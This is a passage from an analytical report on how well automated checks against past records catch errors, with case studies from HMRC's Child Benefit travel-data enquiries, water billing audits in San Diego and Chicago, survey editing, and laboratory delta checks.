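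The agency's argument for saving staff time was reasonable, since manually reviewing all 1.8 million homes would have defeated the purpose of preliminary valuations. But the automatic part of the check only had to compare two numbers the agency already had. Running it before publication would have identified the 5,300 homes with the largest gaps, about 0.3 percent of the total. Even if staff could not have corrected all of those valuations in time, the agency could have warned the owners that it was still checking the figures.

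The agency did more checking on business properties, where preliminary valuations remained in use. In July 2025 its director, Anne-Sofie Jensen, said the agency had carried out extensive quality control and would continue until the final valuations came out, according to a letter from Folketingets Ombudsmand (2025). Because some errors might remain, owners who thought a valuation was skewed could ask the agency to check it.

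### Travel records and Child Benefit

In Britain, the problem was that the checks flagged the wrong people. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants normally have to live in the UK, but after the first award they may not have to confirm anything until the child turns 16. If a family moves abroad without telling HMRC, the payments can continue for years.

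To find such families, HMRC asked the Home Office, the interior ministry, to match Child Benefit claimants with international travel records. A claimant counted as a match if they seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC knew that a match did not prove emigration. The records came mainly from passenger details that airlines collect before departure, so they could include people who had cancelled their trips. They also left out journeys by ferry and through the Channel Tunnel.

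HMRC therefore had experienced officers check payroll data for signs that a claimant had kept a job in the UK during or after the supposed absence. If they found any, HMRC dropped the case and kept paying.

The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) gives the results of a pilot that ran from March to December 2024. HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants and got back 4,262 matches. It removed 79 for reasons such as the claimant's death and another 527 (12 percent) because of the payroll check. It opened enquiries into the other 3,656 and suspended their payments while it waited for evidence. It found 2,245 of these claimants (61 percent) ineligible, compared with about 50 percent in its other Child Benefit enquiries.

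Because the sample was random, the pilot also gives a rough lower limit for the base rate of ineligibility. At least 1.1 percent of the 200,000 claimants were ineligible, if HMRC judged these cases correctly. The true rate must be higher if the travel data missed any ineligible claimants, but the pilot did not examine claimants without a match, so its recall can't be calculated. The 527 claimants whom the payroll check removed could also include ineligible people, since a person can be on a British payroll while living abroad.

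HMRC's early figures for the pilot were more favourable. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit* lists 933 of the 3,656 claimants as eligible, which would mean a precision of 74 percent. The later count is 1,411 eligible claimants. Claimants can ask HMRC to reconsider a decision, so an apparently finished case can be reclassified.

### Dropping the payroll check

In autumn 2024, the government announced funding for 180 more counter-fraud staff, according to HM Treasury's *Child Benefit* (2025). HMRC planned to run the wider programme with staff who had checked tax credits, an older benefit, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary workers.

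The payroll check required officers to recognise occupational pensions, which don't show that someone works in the UK, and to allow for gaps in pay, international employers and company directors. HMRC thought this was too complicated for inexperienced staff. At a workshop in May 2025, its employees decided to move the check from the start of the process to the end. No single senior official was responsible for the programme, and nobody formally assessed how the change would affect eligible families.

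The first rollout began in August 2025. By October, HMRC had opened enquiries into 23,794 claimants and suspended their payments. It told auditors that the process was not fully automated because staff made each decision to suspend. But those staff did not have the payroll record, the main evidence that could have contradicted the travel data.

The National Audit Office compared the outcomes as of April 2026:

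| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by a payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Still unresolved | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The pilot's 54 percent is lower than the 61 percent above because it includes the claimants the payroll check removed before an enquiry. The auditors included them to make the two stages more comparable.

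For the same reason, the fall from 54 to 38 percent doesn't measure the effect of dropping the check. Both percentages include everyone HMRC cleared using payroll data. Dropping the check affected how those people were treated before they were cleared. In the pilot, the 527 claimants with a job in the UK kept their payments and never got a letter. In the rollout, HMRC suspended the payments of all 5,327 such claimants and cleared them only after bringing back a simplified version of the check.

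If that simplified check had come first and cleared the same people, HMRC would have opened 18,467 enquiries instead of 23,794. The 9,010 ineligible claimants would have made up 49 percent of the enquiries instead of 38 percent. That is still below the pilot's 61 percent, so something else must also have changed.

### Other reasons for the lower percentage

The travel data in the rollout covered absences over the previous five years instead of 12 months. HMRC had not planned this change and noticed it only after the rollout had begun. A longer period can include more people who have since returned and are now eligible, or who had a child only after returning. The share of claimants with a match was about the same as in the pilot, so that figure did not show that the mix of people matched was different.

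HMRC's explanation is that from October it let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. The auditors agreed that this probably lowered the standard of proof. If so, some people who would have counted as ineligible in the pilot counted as eligible in the rollout, and the travel data may have been better than the 38 percent suggests. The simplified payroll check was also less thorough than the original and favoured the claimant.

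A longer form may have had the opposite effect. Claimants whose travel records showed a trip to the European Economic Area, which HMRC believes were the majority, received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. HMRC stopped paying people who did not reply, so an eligible parent who gave up on the form could be counted as ineligible. The 628 unresolved cases matter less, because even if all of them turned out to be ineligible, the share would rise only to about 41 percent.

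These explanations are compatible, and the published totals aren't enough to distinguish between them. HMRC could learn more by comparing recent absences with older ones, and by comparing claimants who sent documents with those who only telephoned. A better test would have been to run the payroll check first for a random half of the matches.

Timing also distorted the results. In January 2026, HMRC's head, John-Paul Marks, reported that only 1,109 of those who had lost payments, just under 5 percent, were non-compliant, according to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026). Another 5,600 enquiries were open. By April the non-compliant share had risen to 38 percent. Eligible parents had a strong reason to reply quickly, while HMRC had to wait before closing cases where people never answered. By the end of December, it had completed 93 percent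 of eligible cases but only 10 percent of ineligible cases.

The two counts also differ for the eligible group. About 17,000 claimants had their payments restored by January, but only 14,156 appear as eligible or cleared in April. HMRC may have reversed some decisions or counted restored payments differently.

### Who lost their payments

The 14,156 eligible claimants were 59 percent of those whose payments HMRC suspended. The National Audit Office's summary of the findings refers to "over 8000" genuine claimants, which leaves out the 5,327 who also lost their payments before the later payroll check cleared them.

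The checks were predictably weak in Northern Ireland, because many residents fly from Dublin and nobody checks passports at the land border with Ireland. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes a Belfast mother who flew to Italy in May 2025 and came home through Dublin. The Home Office had no record of her return, so HMRC stopped her Child Benefit and asked for bank statements, a school letter and hospital records. About 800 of the claimants in the first rollout lived in Northern Ireland.

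Simon Pilbrow, from Staines-upon-Thames near London, flew out of and back into Heathrow for a five-day holiday in Vienna in 2023, but HMRC told him it had no record of his return. He works at the supermarket chain Tesco, so a payroll check would probably have cleared him. A 12-month search period would have excluded the holiday.

Parents who are self-employed or living on benefits may have no payroll record even if they have never left the country, so an empty record is not evidence that they have emigrated. HMRC has to find another source or ask them. It was exploring tax returns, border entry records, benefit data and credit reference data, but had not yet found another source that reliably improved its assessment of residence.

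HMRC noticed the problem in mid-October 2025, mainly because more claimants were calling. In the week beginning 13 October it handled 2,156 calls about the programme. The following week it opened 5,240 new enquiries, more than in any other week. It stopped opening them at the end of the month. The number of complaints about Child Benefit as a whole had not risen. Complaints from a few thousand families can easily go unnoticed in a total that covers millions, so HMRC needed figures for this programme alone.

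HMRC then trained the new staff to do a simplified payroll check and had restored the 5,327 payments by mid-November. This weakens the original reason for postponing the check, although the simplified version required less judgement than the one HMRC had thought too difficult. HMRC also apologised and gave claimants four more weeks to reply. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, an average of about £63.

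### Savings that leave out eligible families

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million before costs, compared with the £128 million it had expected in 2025-26. The estimate is lower because it assumes fewer ineligible claimants, about 9,500 compared with the 20,475 HMRC had planned to find that year. The saving per ineligible claimant is about £6,300 in both cases.

HMRC saved nothing by suspending the payments of 5,327 people with jobs in the UK, because it had to pay them the money it had withheld. It also had to answer their calls and process their cases. Keeping the original check would have taken time from experienced staff at the start but avoided much of this work. HMRC has not published what the extra work cost, so the net effect on its budget is unclear.

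HMRC used the pilot to forecast savings of £366 million over five years. It expected this work and some smaller compliance work to return about £14 for every £1 spent, compared with the government's usual minimum of £3. The return can exceed that minimum even when the rate of false alarms is very high. If each enquiry cost the same as in the pilot, and finding each ineligible claimant saved the same amount, the return would stay above £3 until precision fell from 61 percent to about 13 percent. HMRC could suspend the payments of almost seven eligible families for every ineligible one and still meet the target, because the calculation leaves out the eligible families' lost income and the time they spend gathering documents.

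Before the rollout, HMRC had described this burden as small and administrative. It argued that checking a few suspicious cases was better than regularly asking all 6.9 million families to confirm their eligibility. That is a fair argument for using travel data to choose which cases to check, but it doesn't justify stopping payments before asking the families any questions.

### The redesigned second rollout

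HMRC restarted the programme in March 2026 with the payroll check as the first step again. It also removed cases where the child was born after the absence, and cases where someone from Northern Ireland had travelled to Ireland. It initially excluded other travellers from Northern Ireland too, but brought them back in April because their rate of non-compliance was similar to that in the rest of the UK. The Home Office now includes ferry and rail journeys, so someone who flies out and returns by train is less likely to become a match.

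HMRC no longer suspends payments when it opens an enquiry. Claimants have a month to answer the first letter, and HMRC stops payments only if they don't. They then have another month to send evidence before HMRC makes a decision. They need two kinds of evidence instead of four, and don't need letters from a school or doctor. Since April they have been able to send the evidence online.

The extra month costs little compared with the expected savings. At 2026-27 rates, a family with two children gets £44.95 a week, or about £195 a month. That is about 3 percent of the £6,300 that HMRC expects to save by stopping an ineligible claim, and HMRC may be able to reclaim the £195. With the change, an eligible family's payments never stop if it receives the letter and answers it. A family that has moved house within the UK could still miss the letter and lose its payments.

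At first HMRC opened at most 50 new enquiries a week. A separate team checked how staff had handled every case, and staff called or texted claimants to ask whether they understood the letters. In the second half of April HMRC raised the limit to 100 a week, or about 5,200 a year. Its five-year forecast assumed about 15,000 ineligible claimants a year, so at this pace it can't reach the forecast savings even if every enquiry finds an ineligible claimant. HMRC expects to open more enquiries as it gains confidence in the process.

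The National Audit Office's June 2026 report had no outcome figures for the second rollout. In later figures, a higher share of ineligible claimants among those selected would show that the redesigned process selects cases better, but not how much of the improvement comes from the payroll check, because HMRC changed the travel data, the exclusions and the evidence rules at the same time. To measure the payroll check's effect, HMRC could record which check removed each match and send a simple enquiry, without suspending payments, to a small random sample of the people the payroll check removed. If nearly all of them still lived in the UK, the check would be preventing false alarms while causing HMRC to miss few ineligible claimants.

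## How well they work in billing, official statistics and medical laboratories

Nobody can calculate recall from the Danish or British figures, and few tax or benefit agencies publish even the precision of their checks. Better measurements come from utilities, statistical offices and hospital laboratories, which also compare new figures with old ones but can more often find out which figures were wrong. A utility can reread a meter, a statistical office keeps both the original and corrected survey answers, and researchers can deliberately swap two patients' blood results to test whether a check flags them.

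### Checking meter readings

Utilities check each meter reading through a procedure called validation, editing and estimation. If a reading fails the tests and nobody can confirm it, they replace it with an estimate, usually based on the customer's earlier use.

The high/low check is the main comparison with past data. For meters that record electricity use at short intervals, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Standards for Validating, Editing, and Estimating Monthly and Interval Data* compare average daily use with the same month of the previous year. The data fail if the two differ by more than 50 percent. If there are no data from a year earlier, the baseline is the previous month. The check does not apply to customers who have neither.

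A working-group draft for monthly readings, also from the California Public Utilities Commission, allows a wider range, from 40 to 200 percent of the earlier daily use. A household that used 20 kilowatt-hours a day last June would pass the interval check if it used 10 to 30 a day this June, and the monthly check if it used 8 to 40.

The draft also lets companies base the limits on how much similar customers' use has changed. In its worked example, a reading from a household that used 400 kilowatt-hours last month is flagged if it is below 354 or above 446. The limits can be this narrow because similar customers' use already reflects the weather. Narrow limits can catch smaller errors, but a week with guests might be enough to trigger a flag.

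If a monthly reading fails the high/low check, the company can read the meter again. If an immediate second reading differs, the company treats the first as a misreading and repeats the check. If the second reading is the same, the company accepts it. This works well for misreadings, but the check is also meant to find meters that run fast and bills calculated with the wrong multiplier. A second reading of a fast meter will give the same wrong value as the first.

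Customers with irregular use can fail the check month after month without any error. If three consecutive failures turn out to reflect real use, the company may stop applying the check to that customer. If the cause is temporary, such as a factory adding a second shift, the company must review the exemption at least once a year. Exemptions save work, but the exempt customers lose the check's protection. A benefit office that did the same would exempt mainly people with unstable earnings, whose awards are probably the hardest to calculate correctly.

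California's rules date from the 1990s, but the high/low check is still a standard part of billing software, as Oracle's *Configuring VEE Rules* shows.

### San Diego's water bills in 2017

San Diego's water department issued about 1.32 million bills to single-family homes in 2017. Its software flagged 57,117 readings, or 4.3 percent. Staff corrected 18,728 readings before billing and another 2,750 after customers had received a wrong bill, according to the San Diego Office of the City Auditor's *Performance Audit of the Public Utilities Department's Water Billing Operations* (2018).

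If all the early corrections came from flagged readings, precision was about 33 percent. The audit also reports an average correction rate of about 26 percent for flagged readings, so probably between a quarter and a third of the flags were right.

The department corrected 87 percent of the known errors before billing. The true share must be lower if some errors were never discovered, and the auditors thought there were probably a relatively small number of these. Many of the late corrections probably followed customer complaints, and people seldom complain about a bill that is too low.

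Water meters show total use since installation, so the next reading can also reveal some errors. If a meter reader enters a figure that is far too high, the next correct reading will be lower, and the customer will seem to have used a negative amount of water. The auditors used this to check a high bill for a home in Point Loma, where use had more than tripled without triggering a flag. The next reading showed no negative use, so they concluded that the bill was probably right.

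A smaller misreading only makes the next bill lower. The customer eventually pays for the right amount of water, but may pay too much because San Diego charges higher rates for heavy use. In the auditors' example, a household that uses 18 units of water in two months owes $141. Overstating its use by 31 units, the size of the median correction that year, raises the bill to $409.

New meters triggered many false alarms. The department installed about 31,000 in 2017, and its software flagged the first reading from 4,500 of them. Only 89 of those readings needed correcting, a precision of about 2 percent. A new meter interrupts a customer's record, much as Norway's new valuation model did for home values.

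The meter readers' handheld devices provided an earlier check by warning them about readings outside the expected range. After three failed attempts to enter a reading, a device was supposed to lock until a supervisor entered a code. But meter readers told the auditors that they knew ways around the lock, and the department could not find its log of when supervisors had used the codes.

The department concluded that one meter reader had entered false readings. It corrected 2,686 of this person's readings, 77 percent of them before billing, compared with 89 percent for everyone else. The share may be lower because people who invent readings choose plausible ones. Another possible reason is that a cluster of complaints led the department to investigate this reader's work, which would have uncovered errors that nobody looked for elsewhere.

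### Chicago's high/low report

In Chicago, staff in the finance department review unusual readings before the city mails its water bills. They work from a high/low report that is supposed to list accounts whose use has changed by more than 100 percent. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the City's Metered Water Billing* (2026) examined six accounts whose owners had complained about sudden increases. Five of them show how the report failed:

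| Account | Earlier use (thousand gallons) | New use (thousand gallons) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Chicago (South) | 49 | 171 | Not on the report |
| Portage Park | 24 | 474 | Not on the report |
| Lincoln Park | 13 | 625 | Not on the report |
| Belmont Cragin | 52 | 156 | On the report, but staff thought the use was accurate |
| South Chicago (North) | 0 for several months | 2,156 | On the report, but staff took no action |

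The auditors chose these accounts from complaints, so the table doesn't show how often the report fails across the city. But a working 100 percent rule would have flagged all five.

Nobody could say exactly how the report worked. One document described a comparison with the previous reading, and another a comparison with the account's average use over an unspecified period. The city had no specification, so its software contractor tried to work out the rules from the program code. The finance department also said that a bill could drop off the report if staff changed its date or ran the report on the day the bill went out.

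The Portage Park spike came from a duplicated work order. Two technicians replaced the same meter on consecutive days, and the second recorded a final reading of 474 for a meter installed the day before, which should have shown zero. The customer received a bill of $5,806, which the city later corrected. A separate report on replaced meters should also have listed the account, but didn't.

At the Belmont Cragin home, a reviewer checked the tripled water use and accepted it. The city had replaced the meter in June 2022 but recorded a later date, so it charged the customer twice for the same summer, once from an estimate and once from the new meter. The overcharge was $1,150. A reviewer could have found the error by comparing the installation date in the billing system with the technician's work order, but not from the amounts of water alone.

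The South Chicago (North) account received a bill of $23,179. Staff let it through because the meter had previously signalled that water was running continuously, which can mean a leak. That was a plausible reason for high use, but staff didn't establish that it explained this amount.

Unflagged errors can also distort later estimates. When Chicago can't read a meter, its ordinance requires an estimate based on the previous 12 readings, excluding any that are excessive or deficient, but the software includes them. This added between $201 and $268 to the bill in four estimates for two of the accounts, until an actual reading corrected it.

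Chicago could have found the missing flags by entering a made-up account whose use rises twentyfold and checking whether it appeared on the report. Thresholds also need regular review. The Austin Office of the City Auditor's *Water Billing Process* (2014) found that nobody had reviewed the thresholds for unusual readings since the city introduced its billing system in 2011.

### How many flagged survey answers were wrong

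Statistical offices measure the hit rate, the share of flagged values that staff change. It equals precision if staff change every wrong value they review and leave the correct ones alone.

Silva and colleagues calculated precision for Britain's yearly business survey. In 2005 the survey office received 1,712 short questionnaires from catering businesses, and its rules flagged 606 of them (35 percent). Staff changed 32 percent of the flagged values. That precision is close to San Diego's, even though the survey office flagged a far larger share of its records.

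A few rules caused most of the work. In the previous year, two of the 19 rules had each flagged more than 37 percent of these questionnaires, while two others had flagged none. The researchers therefore recommended loosening the rules one at a time, starting with those that flag the most records, and stopping when further changes would save little work or harm the results too much.

One program tests the effect of loosening the rules that flag suspect survey answers. It applies the old and the looser rules to the original answers from past surveys, then compares both results with the version staff had corrected. The comparison shows how many flags would disappear and how many corrections the statistical office would lose.

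In a test on 22,704 short questionnaires from seven sectors, the researchers loosened 16 rules, and the number of flagged questionnaires fell 6 percent, from 10,211 to 9,594. They estimated that the uncorrected errors would change no total by more than 0.65 percent. This estimate is cautious because it adds up the sizes of the errors without letting increases and decreases cancel out.

A reduction of 6 percent is small, but the researchers had aimed for only 5 percent to protect the estimates. Bigger reductions are possible, since the turnover filter described earlier nearly halved the number of flagged catering questionnaires, although the office had no detailed assessment of its overall effect.

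A benefit office has to get each award right, so the number of missed errors matters more to it than the totals. In catering, the looser rules would have given staff 58 fewer questionnaires to check, but would also have failed to flag 136 values that staff had changed.

The method can't measure the recall of the original rules, because it assumes that the data contained no errors once staff had finished. It counts wrong answers as correct if they never triggered a flag.

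### Delta checks on blood tests

In a delta check, a medical laboratory compares a patient's result with the previous one. Nosanchuk and Gottman proposed the method in 1974 to find samples labelled with the wrong patient's name, according to *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks*. Laboratories later computerised it. If a patient's red blood cells were small on Monday and are much larger on Tuesday, the second sample may have come from someone else.

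Laboratories can base the limits on how much patients' results normally change. Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro (2021), in *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory*, calculated the percentage change between consecutive results for 19 different measurements. They set the limits at the 5th and 95th percentiles, so about 10 percent of ordinary changes fall outside them. If the 19 measurements varied independently, a patient tested for all of them would have an 86 percent chance of at least one flag. Many blood measurements are correlated, so the actual chance is lower, but checking more fields in each record still produces more false alarms.

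Delta checks are most useful for measurements that stay fairly constant in one person but differ between people. Laboratories measure this with the index of individuality, the ratio of variation within one person to variation between people. Croatia's *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* advise using delta checks only for frequently ordered tests with a low index.

Delta checks had low precision in a large study of ordinary practice. Schifman, Talbert and Souers (2017), in *Delta check practices and outcomes*, followed 4,505 testing episodes with at least one delta check alert at 49 healthcare facilities. Laboratories found a testing problem in 234 of them, about 5 percent. Only 12 involved a mislabelled sample, the error the check was invented to catch. Contamination, clotting and substances that interfere with the test were all more common.

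Most other alerts reflected real changes in the patient, caused by illness, treatment or a blood transfusion. Laboratories reported 56 percent of the results without change or comment and withheld 3 percent. The 5 percent may understate precision, because staff did not investigate every alert. They acted on 86 percent of the alerts for haemoglobin and potassium, for instance, but on 47 percent of those for glucose.

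Precision also depended on the measurement. Laboratories found a problem behind 3 percent of the alerts for blood urea nitrogen, which reflects kidney function, and 26 percent of those for the concentration of haemoglobin in red blood cells, although there were only 46 haemoglobin alerts. Episodes with several alerts were more likely to involve a problem than those with one.

### Deliberately swapped samples

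Because the study followed only flagged results, it couldn't measure recall. Researchers can measure it by swapping results between patients and counting how many swaps a check flags.

*Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors* (Sürmeli, Staritzbichler and colleagues, 2025) used records from a German hospital. The researchers paired each blood count with the same patient's previous one, from no more than 30 days earlier. They then swapped the newer results between patients on the same ward on the same day until about half of the pairs were mismatched. A machine-learned model used the changes in up to nine measurements to classify each pair as matched or mismatched.

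With all nine measurements, precision was 94 percent and recall was 93 percent. Half the samples in the test were mislabelled, far more than in a real hospital, so the researchers also estimated precision for an error rate of 0.5 percent. The table applies the results to 10,000 samples. The second row is a calculation that keeps the original threshold, and the last two use the researchers' estimates for stricter thresholds.

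| Test conditions | Swapped samples | Swaps found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of samples swapped | 5,000 | about 4,660 | about 310 | 94% |
| 0.5% swapped, same threshold | 50 | about 47 | about 610 | 7% |
| 0.5% swapped, recall set at 80% | 50 | 40 | about 190 | 17% |
| 0.5% swapped, recall set at 50% | 50 | 25 | about 50 | 34% |

Only the base rate changes between the first two rows, and precision falls from 94 to 7 percent. Sürmeli and colleagues say precision may still be too low for clinical use, since staff who see many false alarms may start to ignore correct ones.

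Models that used several measurements were more precise. At 80 percent recall, precision was about 5 percent with one measurement and 16 to 19 percent with four or more. A benefit office could similarly combine changes in the award, household size and rent instead of testing each separately.

Performance in practice could be worse than these figures. The researchers excluded samples taken within 90 days of a transfusion, but Schifman and colleagues found that transfusions caused many real alerts. Some patients were also in both the training and test data.

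The older methods leave plenty of room for improvement. Sürmeli and colleagues cite an estimate that 4.32 of every 1,000 samples are mislabelled and that laboratories detect 1.15 of those. If that is right, ordinary practice catches about 27 percent of mislabelled samples.

Other studies have reported high scores for learned checks, but some of the scores are hard to interpret. *Artificial intelligence in clinical thrombosis and hemostasis* describes a system that was 93.1 percent accurate when tested on 423,290 results and outperformed older delta checks. Accuracy alone isn't enough to judge the system, because if 0.5 percent of samples were swapped, a program that never flagged anything would be 99.5 percent accurate.

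Human experts don't necessarily do better than software when both have the same numbers. *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control* describes an experiment in which Strylewicz and Doctor altered some results from glucose tests and from a test for long-term blood sugar. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a statistical model scored 0.79 at separating altered from unaltered cases, while the best expert scored 0.73. In a related experiment, a similar model beat 7 of 11 laboratory experts. A reviewer therefore needs evidence that the software didn't have, such as a call to the patient's doctor or, in a benefit office, the payroll record.

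### Applying the results to tax and benefits

A tax or benefit agency can't assume that its own check will match San Diego's precision of about 33 percent, because precision depends on the share of outputs that are wrong. In San Diego, about 1.6 percent of readings were known to be wrong. If all the early corrections came from flagged readings, the check flagged 87 percent of the known errors and about 3 percent of the other readings. At those rates, precision would be only 6 percent if 0.2 percent of outputs were wrong, but 77 percent if 10 percent were wrong. Arkansas's care formula had a high error rate, since one fault alone hurt about 19 percent of beneficiaries.

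The stability of the quantity matters just as much. The index of individuality is a useful guide because an agency can calculate a similar ratio from its own records. A state pension that changes once a year but differs between pensioners has a low ratio, so the previous payment is a good baseline. For people paid by the shift, benefit awards may vary almost as much from month to month as between households. The last award is then a poor baseline, and the agency needs current earnings data.

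The harm from delay differs more. A household keeps its water while the utility checks a bill, and usually loses nothing if the bill arrives a few days late. A late blood result can delay treatment, and a late benefit payment can leave a family without money for food. In the earlier example, a review was worthwhile if the chance of error was above about 7 percent. If delay did no harm, the threshold would fall to about 4 percent. A utility can therefore tolerate more false alarms than a benefit office that suspends payments, although the office can reduce the difference by continuing to pay the old amount.

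The fields differ most in how easily staff can establish the truth. Repeating a measurement exposes an error only if the error arose in the repeated step. Reading a meter again can correct a misreading, but testing a mislabelled tube again gives the wrong patient's result a second time. Laboratories need a new sample or another test, such as blood typing, which can't reveal a mix-up if both patients have the same blood group. Sürmeli and colleagues say that hospitals can't definitively confirm such mix-ups in routine work.

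Most disputed tax and benefit decisions resemble the mislabelled tube more than the misread meter, because repeating the process wouldn't reveal the error. Running Arkansas's software again on Ethel Jacobs's answers would have produced the same 35 hours, and only an independent calculation revealed the fault. A valuation is even harder to confirm, because an unsold house has no sale price to compare it with.

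Tax and benefit agencies can still copy the experiment with swapped samples. An office could take 10,000 past awards it has confirmed as correct and alter 50 of them in a test copy, for example by moving a decimal point, exchanging two claimants' rents or leaving out a child. Running the check on this copy would measure its recall for each kind of planted error and its false alarm rate for the unaltered awards, without delaying anyone's payment. The office should report precision at a realistic base rate, as the German researchers did. The measured recall would apply only to the kinds of error the office planted.

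## Errors in single cases that the check misses

An office that tests its check with planted errors has to decide which errors to plant. Misplaced decimal points and swapped records come to mind first, but a comparison with past records is already good at catching those. The table lists seven kinds of error that it tends to miss in a single case. (Errors common to all cases need other checks, which the next section covers.)

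| Kind of error | Why it passes | What can find it |
|---|---|---|
| No history | There is no earlier output to compare | Recalculation from the documents in the file |
| Missing change | The output stayed the same when it should have moved | A list of approved changes, or a corroborating record |
| Error in the baseline | Old and new outputs rest on the same wrong fact | Random audit with an inspection, or a notice listing the recorded facts |
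| Slow drift | Each year's change is below the threshold | Comparison with a fixed older year |
| Small error | The deviation is below the threshold | Random audit |
| Wrong reasons | The amount is normal | A fresh decision from the evidence |
| Wrong yes-or-no decision | A wrong "no" looks like a correct one | A corroborating record, or notice to the person |

### One-off benefits

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) helps families pay for a veteran's burial, the plot and the transport of the body. It normally pays each benefit once, so a family has no earlier payment to serve as a baseline. Since April 2020, software has decided many of these claims by applying rules to data from the application form and from documents such as the death certificate.

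The VA Office of Inspector General's *Delays in Pension Automation Updates Led to Some Burial Transportation Benefits* (2025) examines a random sample of 150 claims that the software completed between January 2023 and March 2024. It estimates that the software handled the burial allowance correctly in 90 percent of claims and the plot allowance in 95 percent, but processed transportation benefits incorrectly in 79 percent. All the sampled claims came from eligible people with a funeral bill on file, so the 79 percent estimate doesn't apply to burial claims in general.

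| What went wrong with transport | Estimated claims | Share of 12,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Software denied a valid claim, and staff later paid it | 4,000 | 32% |
| Nobody paid a valid claim | 1,300 | 11% |
| The family received no decision on transport | 4,700 | 38% |

Some claims belong in more than one row. The first two rows concern money, and the 1,300 unpaid families lost about $743,000, or roughly $570 each. The third row partly concerns paperwork. In about 2,900 of those claims, the family had answered "no" to the question about transport costs, and the department's rules required it to state in the letter that it was denying the benefit.

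A new law caused many of the wrong denials. From 5 January 2023, it extended the transport benefit to veterans buried outside national and certain other veterans' cemeteries, but until August the software had no rule for sending these claims to staff. Comparing these claims with earlier ones would have helped little, because families that chose a private cemetery had usually received nothing for transport, so a payment of zero would have looked normal.

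One veteran's child left the transport question blank but enclosed a funeral bill that showed $495 for transport. The software can't read itemised bills, so it paid the burial allowance but not the $495. The department paid the $495 only in January 2025, after the inspector general's team had pointed out the error. Anyone who recalculated the claim from the bill would have found the error.

The department's own monthly reviews did find the problem, first in a March 2023 report that covered 45 claims and found errors of some kind in nine. After the August update, the software sent possible transport claims to staff, who also re-examined about 5,600 older claims. But an October 2022 review had found that letters were omitting transport decisions, and the software fix for that was still pending in December 2024.

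### Changes that never reached the bill

In Fayette County, Kentucky, the owners of 53 homes asked to move to a higher-tax district to get services such as street lights and street cleaning. The city of Lexington provided the services, but officials failed to record the move properly, so the owners paid the old rate for nearly eight years. *KY homeowners get 8 years of free services* (2022), a Don't Mess With Taxes blog post that draws on the Lexington Herald-Leader's reporting, puts the lost revenue at about $200,000. That total is plausible, since the move should have added just over $450 a year to the average bill, or about $24,000 a year for all 53 homes.

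In this case, the check would have passed the wrong bills every time because they matched the previous year's, and it might have raised 53 flags on the correct ones. To catch a missing change, the city needed a list of the changes it had approved and a later check that each one had reached the bill. Entries would have had to stay on that list for a long time, because a change of district takes almost a year and a half to show up in the numbers, according to a council member quoted in WEKU's *Lexington city council member discusses more property tax adjustments* (2022).

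Lexington also had a record of where it collected waste and lit the streets, which it could compare with its tax bills. The city has seven tax districts, each for a different combination of waste collection, street lights and street cleaning. A home that gets all three services but is taxed at the rate for none is in the wrong district, regardless of what the owner paid last year.

A city working group eventually looked for such mismatches across the county and found 1,181 parcels in the wrong district (James, 2022, *Sorting out taxing district errors could mean hikes for some Lexington residents*). Some owners were paying for services they didn't get, and others were not being charged for services they received. The city expected the corrections to bring in nearly $400,000 more and did not ask undercharged owners for back payments.

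### Errors already in the baseline

In 1987, an assessor in Racine, Wisconsin, viewed a small house from the outside and mistook a pair of attic windows for a bedroom. The assessor added 500 nonexistent square feet to the property record, and the owner overpaid property tax for 24 years, according to The American Genius' *Widow overcharged on property taxes for nearly 25 years, no restitution*. The recorded size was the same every year, so comparing it with the previous year's would have made the wrong value look correct each time.

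Comparing the house with similar ones might not have helped either. The assessor's office would have chosen homes with the same recorded floor area, and next to those the value would have looked right. The error had affected both the value and the choice of comparison group. (Norway's undervalued homes could likewise pass a comparison with their own past.)

An agency can find errors such as an extra bedroom in a home's record by inspecting a random sample of homes from the inside. It can also send owners the facts behind the valuation, such as the number of bedrooms and the floor area. The owner of a one-bedroom home will notice if the record lists two, but can't tell this from the total valuation alone.

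When an error is discovered late, the owner may get back only part of the money, or none of it, as happened to the Racine owner. In July 2026 the city of Douglasville, Georgia, found that a longstanding mapping error had made an owner pay property tax they did not owe, and it promised to refund three years of payments, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta city gives resident refund after owner pays property tax* (2026).

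### Slow drift

Suppose a household uses $1,000 worth of water a year, but a faulty meter makes each annual bill 4 percent higher than the last. After n years the bill is $1,000 × 1.04ⁿ. The utility flags any bill that differs from the previous year's by more than 10 percent, so this check never catches the error.

| Year | Bill | Change from the year before | Change from year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
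| 1 | $1,040 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | $1,082 | 4% | 8% |
| 3 | $1,125 | 4% | 12% |
| 5 | $1,217 | 4% | 22% |
| 10 | $1,480 | 4% | 48% |

The bill passes the check every year, but after ten years it is 48 percent too high and the household has overpaid by $2,486. If the utility also compares each bill with the bill from year 0, the same 10 percent limit catches the error in the third year. If the utility then holds the third bill, the household has overpaid by only $122.

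A comparison with a fixed year must allow for genuine growth. Fayette County values property every four years, and its valuation administrator, David O'Neill, told WUKY (2024) that increases of 30 to 50 percent can be fairly common when prices rise 10 percent a year. A 10 percent limit on increases would flag nearly all of those values, even though they are correct.

The agency can divide a bill's actual growth by its expected growth. If water rates rise by 3 percent a year and the meter fault adds 4 percent, the bill grows by about 7 percent a year, still under the limit. After ten years it is $1,989, while the correct bill is $1,344. The ratio is 1.48, so the 48 percent error is visible again.

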